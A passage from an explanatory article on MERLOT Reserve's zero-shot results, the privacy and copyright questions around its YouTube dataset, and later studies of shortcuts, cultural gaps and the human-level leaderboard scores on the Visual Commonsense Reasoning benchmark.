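Sound can help more directly on tests that include it, such as TVQA, which uses television clips. With frames and subtitles, the large Reserve scored 85.6% on the test set, against 78.4% for MERLOT. With the soundtrack instead of subtitles, it scored 84.8%, so it could follow the dialogue almost as well from the actors' voices. Averaging the two sets of predictions raised the score to 86.1%, below the human score of 89.4%. Reserve therefore achieved most of its improvement over MERLOT without sound at test time.

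On Kinetics-600, where a model sorts ten-second clips into 600 activities, sound made a larger difference. The large version of Reserve scored 89.4% without sound and 91.1% with it. The best earlier model, MTV-Huge, had scored 89.6% without sound, so Reserve beat it only with sound.

Reserve can also answer some questions zero-shot, because it has learned to match phrases to gaps. The team turned a question such as "What did the person do with the bottle?" into "The person [gap] the bottle" and had the model pick the answer whose vector was closest to the gap's. They tested this on STAR, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in short videos. The base model scored 40.5%, above the 36.7% of ClipBERT, a video model trained on STAR.

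This sounds like strong evidence of script knowledge, but CLIP scored 38.7%, also without training on STAR. CLIP rated each frame separately, and the team averaged the ratings, so it had no means of relating one moment to the next. ClipBERT's score was evidently easy to beat without any understanding of time. The breakdown by question type, in per cent, was:

| | Interaction | Sequence | Prediction | Feasibility | Overall |
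|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.9 | 41.7 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Reserve, base, with sound | 44.8 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Reserve, base, no sound | 44.4 | 40.1 | 38.1 | 35.0 | 39.4 |
| Reserve, large, with sound | 43.9 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 39.4 |
| Reserve, large, no sound | 42.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 | 32.2 | 38.3 |

Reserve's advantage over CLIP comes mainly from questions about interactions, such as the one about the bottle. On questions about sequence, the base model with sound led CLIP by only 0.7 points, and ClipBERT beat both with 43.6%. Without sound, the large Reserve model scored slightly below CLIP overall.

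Oddly, the large model did worse than the base one. The team suspected that it was more sensitive to grammar. If the right answer is "pick up", the completed sentence reads "The person pick up the bottle", and the large model sometimes rejected answers that produced such ungrammatical sentences. Rewording the questions might therefore raise its score.

The paper describes the results on three other zero-shot tests as competitive, but only some of them are. EPIC-Kitchens tests how well a model predicts what a cook will do one second after a clip ends. The large Reserve model came close to the best trained system on the verb (24.0% against 25.6%) and the noun (25.5% against 28.8%), but it got both right less than half as often (5.8% against 12.6%). It scored 31.0% on filling in blanks in film descriptions. CLIP scored about 2% because it tended to choose words that suited the picture but not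 the sentence, such as "the mailman smiles off" for "the mailman takes off". On open questions about web videos, Reserve's 5.8% was nearly double the previous zero-shot record, but well below the 43.1% that MERLOT had scored after fine-tuning.

Reserve's 40-second window also limits what it can learn about how events unfold. The window can hold one step of a recipe, but not a whole restaurant meal of the kind Schank wrote out as a script. The model can match text and sounds to a video but cannot generate them, and it still relies on automatic transcripts.

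### Using people's videos

For both MERLOT and Reserve, the team favored public channels that earn money from advertising. They reasoned that such channels belong to companies, such as news outlets, or to people who make videos for a living and know that strangers will watch. This preference explains why MERLOT's data contained so much local news.

The team released YT-Temporal-1B as a list of video IDs, so users must download the videos from YouTube themselves. If a creator deletes a video, future users can no longer download it from there. The paper presents this as a right to opt out, but deletion does not affect copies that researchers have already made or models already trained on the video. The paper says that the team released only the IDs, but the project page also offers files with the videos' titles and descriptions. The paper describes no attempt to notify creators or ask for their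 permission.

Zellers and colleagues wrote that their research could be seen as fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without a license. They gave no detailed legal argument, and restricted the IDs and trained models to research use. Other researchers appear to have used the dataset since. The training data for *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a self-supervised video model, include 1.4 million hours of video from YT1B. YouTube creators have sued several companies for scraping videos to train AI, but the claims in *Ted Entertainment, Inc. v. Nvidia Corporation* (2025) and *Ted Entertainment, Inc. v. Snap Inc* (2026) center on other datasets. One of these is HowTo100M, whose channels were a starting point for MERLOT's collection.

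The team also tested whether Reserve could identify people. They chose 120 celebrities, with 100 samples of each, and had the model pick the name from the full list. It was right 10.7% of the time from a face, 10.8% from a voice and 9.6% from both, compared with 0.8% for guessing. Reserve reliably recognized only a few very famous people, among them Oprah Winfrey and LeBron James. CLIP reached 86.0% from faces. The team thought this was because news photographs on the web often have names in their captions, whereas people in videos seldom say the name of whoever is on screen.

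Zellers and colleagues argued that a model that identifies celebrities poorly would do even worse with private individuals, who appear in far fewer videos. That is reasonable for the model as released, but the test did not cover versions fine-tuned on labeled faces or voices. They acknowledged that such models could help with surveillance even without naming anyone, for example by picking out activities of interest in hours of footage.

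## 2019 to 2026: How the test and the claims about grounding held up

### What the authors claimed about grounding

In the dissertation, Zellers called the leading language and vision models of the time "ungrounded", because they had learned only from text or from data that people had annotated with text. Zellers described MERLOT and MERLOT Reserve as "just a step towards grounding", but argued that future AI systems should adopt their principles.

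In *Grounded Causal Commonsense Reasoning*, a set of slides for a 2021 workshop, Choi presented MERLOT as a response to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described around 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would find that every entry leads to more Chinese words, and would never learn what any of them refer to. Harnad argued that at least some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to things in the world. A model that has only processed text is in much the same position as the dictionary reader.

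The slides pair MERLOT with PIGLeT, another model from the same group, which was trained on actions such as heating a pan in a simulated house. PIGLeT was over 10 percentage points more accurate at predicting the results of actions than T5, a language model 100 times its size. In one example, T5 predicted that emptying a mug would also empty the sink. But PIGLeT received each object's state as a list of attributes, such as an egg's temperature, rather than an image. Its success is therefore better evidence for learning from cause and effect than for learning from images.

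Choi reported MERLOT's results on picture stories, video questions and VCR. All of these tests include pictures, so they can't show whether training on videos improved the model's grasp of language. Testing that would require comparing a model trained on videos with one trained on the same transcripts without the frames, using text-only questions.

Zellers also had doubts about the approach. People learn by acting in the world and choosing what to explore, whereas models learn from fixed datasets, and Zellers suggested in the dissertation that the field may have to move to open-ended environments. MERLOT has the same limitation, since it learned from a fixed set of downloaded videos. Zellers was not sure that larger models would help either. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might encode a vast number of facts about cups without making it any easier to connect reading about a cup with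 seeing or using one.

In an essay from the same year, *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) gave language a more central role, arguing that researchers should represent common sense in ordinary sentences. She mainly criticized formal logic, whose hand-written rules had proved too brittle outside toy problems. She pointed to COMET, a language model that her group had trained on a large collection of written commonsense facts. Given that Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, COMET predicted that he wanted to start a fire. The essay does not reject perception, and it lists integrating perception with language among the problems still to solve.

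In the essay, Choi also criticizes tests with fixed options. Her example is a drawing of one monster chasing another through a tunnel. Viewers see at once that the pursuer is hostile and the other monster is afraid, although the two faces are identical. They don't first consider and reject the idea that the monsters are standing on one foot. Most reasoning benchmarks have a model score every option and pick the highest, which is how R2C answers VCR. The criticism applies only partly to VCR, because its options are full sentences rather than a short list of labels. *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (2025) went further and had a model write its own answers and explanations, on the grounds that choosing among options is hard to apply more generally.

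### Matching tags instead of reading the scene

Adversarial Matching keeps an answer's wording from giving it away, but it protects less against clues in how an answer relates to its question. In *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Ye and Kovashka (2021) found that people answering a question tend to repeat the names of whoever it is about, which can give away the correct option. For the question "What does person1 think of person2's dress?", only the correct option contains "person1", "person2" and "dress".

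The correct option shared the most tags with the question in 67.8% of Q→A items and 65.2% of QA→R items. A program that only counted shared tags could therefore score up to 67.8% on Q→A, or less if options often tied. R2C, which used the image, scored 65.1% on Q→A.

To test whether models relied on this shortcut, the researchers reworded the options for 16,154 validation questions about a single person. They replaced tags with pronouns in the correct options, and replaced pronouns and other people's tags with the tag from the question in the wrong ones. For a question about where person2 is going, the correct answer changed from "person2 is going into the store" to "He is going into the store", and a wrong answer about person1 going to the bathroom became one about person2. R2C then chose the wrong answer about the bathroom.

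Across four models, accuracy fell by an average of about five points on answers and six on rationales. It fell by only one or two points on questions about groups of people, where the writers had repeated tags less often. These drops suggest that tag matching contributed to the scores but does not account for most of them. The rewording may also have caused part of the drop. Ye and Kovashka assumed that changing the person in a wrong option rarely matters, but Adversarial Matching picks wrong options that suit the question, so some could become plausible when they refer to the right person.

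A harsher test hid one word in each option. The researchers used a trained model and the answer key to find the word whose removal would hurt performance most. About a quarter of these words were person tags. Three models with other designs lost 14 to 15 points on answers and 18 to 20 on rationales. The test was designed as a worst case, but most options are long enough that a careful reader could still understand them with one word missing.

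Ye and Kovashka also tried to fix the problem by hiding 30% of the words in the options at the start of training and gradually reducing the share, so that the model had to learn from whole sentences. One model's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.9% on the original questions and from 63.3% to 65.9% on the reworded ones about a single person.

### Rationales without the question or the picture

The rationale stage was meant to test whether models chose the correct answer for the right reasons. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, removed the question from this stage, leaving the picture, the correct answer and the four rationales. R2C's accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 66.3%, and two later models lost 0.8 and 0.1 points. The researchers concluded that models pick the rationale that shares the most words with the answer. The result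 is weaker evidence than it looks, because VCR's answers are full sentences, and a reader can roughly guess the question from an answer saying that person4 is telling the server whose pancakes these are.

They also reworded the questions and options with an online paraphrasing tool, which lowered R2C's accuracy from 63.8% to 52.8% on answers and from 67.2% to 54.7% on rationales. But the tool sometimes produced poor English. It changed "He's about to start singing" to "He's around to begin singing", which would confuse some people too.

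To fix this, Li and colleagues added a third task, in which a model chooses the answer when given the rationale, to link the other two. They reported that this improved all five models they tried. The gains on the test set may be small. On the *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* leaderboard, UNITER scored 59.0 in entries from Shandong University that appear to use this method, against 58.6 with the two stages trained independently.

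In a later study, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?*, removed the picture instead. They used models that had learned from captioned images before fine-tuning on VCR. Validation accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | 74.4 | 76.9 | 57.5 |
| UNITER, no picture | 59.6 | 68.6 | 41.0 |
| VL-BERT | 72.6 | 74.0 | 54.0 |
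| VL-BERT, no picture | 58.8 | 66.0 | 38.9 |
| VILLA | 75.4 | 78.7 | 59.5 |
| VILLA, no picture | 60.5 | 71.0 | 43.1 |

As with R2C, removing the picture lowered scores more on answers (about 14 points) than on rationales (about 8). Without the picture, VILLA scored 43.1, the same as R2C's validation score with it, so better processing of text was enough to make up for not seeing the scene.

The researchers also replaced each person tag at random, so that a sentence might refer to the wrong person or even to a table. The combined scores fell by no more than 1.1 points. A model that used the tags to work out who was doing what should have lost far more.

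Pretraining on captioned images raised the combined VCR score by 1.8 to 4.5 points, but raised scores on matching images with captions by 6 to 13 points. This fits the MERLOT team's complaint that captions are too literal to teach common sense. Li and colleagues did not test MERLOT, which was trained on video and marks people with colored outlines, so their findings may not apply to it.

They also found that models chose the right rationale about three quarters of the time, whether or not they had answered the question correctly. They took this as a sign that the two choices rest on different reasoning. But human scores show the same independence. People score 91.0% on answers and 93.0% on rationales, so they would get both right 84.6% of the time if success on one stage had no bearing on the other, and the actual figure is 85.0%. The independence therefore reflects VCR's two separate stages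 more than how models reason.

### Weddings outside the West

VCR's questions depend on customs as well as physical facts, and its films are mostly Western. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Broaden the Vision*, built a companion test, GD-VCR, with 886 questions about 328 images from films and television in four regions. They asked for scenes with local character, such as weddings, funerals and festivals, and had people familiar with each region write the questions. The test has answers but no rationales. Two models trained on VCR scored as follows, in per cent:

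| | VisualBERT | ViLBERT | BERT, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 64.4 | 67.3 | 37.1 |
| South Asia | 54.9 | 63.6 | 33.5 |
| Africa | 47.5 | 59.7 | 34.3 |
| East Asia | 45.5 | 50.2 | 35.5 |

The text-only scores differ little by region, so the wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the gap. VisualBERT did about equally well everywhere on simple questions, such as what somebody is wearing, but the gap appeared on questions that required an inference. For example, a Western bride usually wears white, while a bride at a traditional Chinese wedding often wears red and has a red cloth over her face. A model can recognize the clothes without identifying the event as a wedding.

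Workers in the United States and Britain scored between 83% and 93% on every region. They answered only 40 questions per region, so the differences between regions are uncertain, but people evidently handled unfamiliar customs much better than the models did. The African part is also small, with 108 questions about 40 images.

ViLBERT's gaps may be smaller because its pretraining data included 3.3 million captioned images, compared with about 80,000 for VisualBERT. To address such gaps, *GD-COMET* (2023) introduced a model that generates commonsense inferences for different cultures. Supplying these inferences to a vision model improved its results on GD-VCR.

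### Reaching the human score

The *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* leaderboard records how models closed the gap with people. These are some of the record scores, in per cent:

| Date | Entry | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| September 2019 | UNITER, 10 models combined | 79.8 | 83.4 | 66.8 |
| June 2020 | ERNIE-ViL, 15 models combined | 81.6 | 86.1 | 70.5 |
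| January 2022 | VLUA+ | 84.8 | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| November 2022 | HunYuan_vcr | 85.8 | 88.0 | 75.6 |
| September 2023 | GPT4RoI | 89.4 | 91.0 | 81.6 |
| July 2024 | OV-Grounding | 91.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 |
| | Humans | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

GPT4RoI's six-point gain on VCR was the largest in more than four years. *GPT4RoI* (2023) describes a model that joins a large language model to features from particular regions of a still image, which suits VCR's outlined people and objects. The 13-billion-parameter version set the record after its developers fine-tuned it on VCR's answer format. MERLOT, by contrast, was designed to learn from video how events unfold.

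OV-Grounding, the entry that equaled the human score, is anonymous. The leaderboard links no paper for it and gives no details of its training, so readers can't tell from it whether the model learned from video or sound. Among the high-ranking entries, the one that most clearly builds on the MERLOT work is from February 2022 and combines MERLOT Reserve with another model, VQA-GNN. The combination scored 74.0, compared with 71.5 for MERLOT Reserve alone and 62.8 for VQA-GNN alone.

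The leaderboard also lists a March 2023 score of 56.2 for GPT-4, from an experiment in which Zellers gave it four examples. The leaderboard doesn't show whether GPT-4 received the picture or a written description, so the score can't be compared with the others.

The shortcut studies all used models from before GPT4RoI, so they didn't test how far the top two entries depend on repeated tags or how well those entries would do without the picture. Matching the human score therefore shows that a model can answer VCR's multiple-choice items as reliably as a small panel of workers, but not that it does so by understanding the scene.

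Researchers still use VCR. *MMCOMET* (2026) introduced a large collection of commonsense statements linked to images and used it to help models with tasks including VCR. In a handful of examples, models without these statements tended to choose rationales that mentioned whatever stood out in the picture. But for one picture of a surprised person, the model chose the wrong rationale even though the system had retrieved the apt phrase "widens eyes in alarm".

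### Common sense from large-scale training

*Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Mahmud, Barua and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 studies and described a change in where vision systems get their common sense. Before 2019, most drew on collections of facts that people had compiled by hand. From 2019 to 2021, researchers had models look up facts as needed. Since 2022, large models such as Flamingo and GPT-4V have absorbed much of this knowledge during pretraining, which makes it harder to inspect or correct. This supports the MERLOT team's decision to have models learn common sense from large amounts of data instead of written rules. It doesn't settle whether common sense requires perception, since these models learned from text and images together.

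By 2024, Choi was more impressed with what models could learn from text. In the Quanta Magazine podcast interview *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, she said that GPT-4 had acquired more common sense than any earlier AI but was still brittle. For example, ChatGPT had answered that if five items of clothing take five hours to dry in the sun, thirty items take thirty hours, when the correct answer is still five. After the error seemed fixed, she asked about a shirt that takes three hours and trousers that take five, and it again did unnecessary arithmetic.

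Choi was asked whether AI would need a body to acquire common sense. She replied that this was unclear, and that AI with only a language interface "can still do a lot". Zellers took a stronger position in the dissertation, suggesting that language models struggle with everyday situations perhaps because they are ungrounded.

Her explanation for the laundry errors still leaves a role for video. She told Quanta Magazine that people seldom write down what everyone knows, so a model that learns from text may never come across it. They seldom say it aloud either, as the MERLOT team found with the guitarist. But a video of a full clothesline shows the shirts drying side by side, even if no one mentions it. The MERLOT experiments did not test whether a model can learn such a fact from the frames and use it to answer a question in words.
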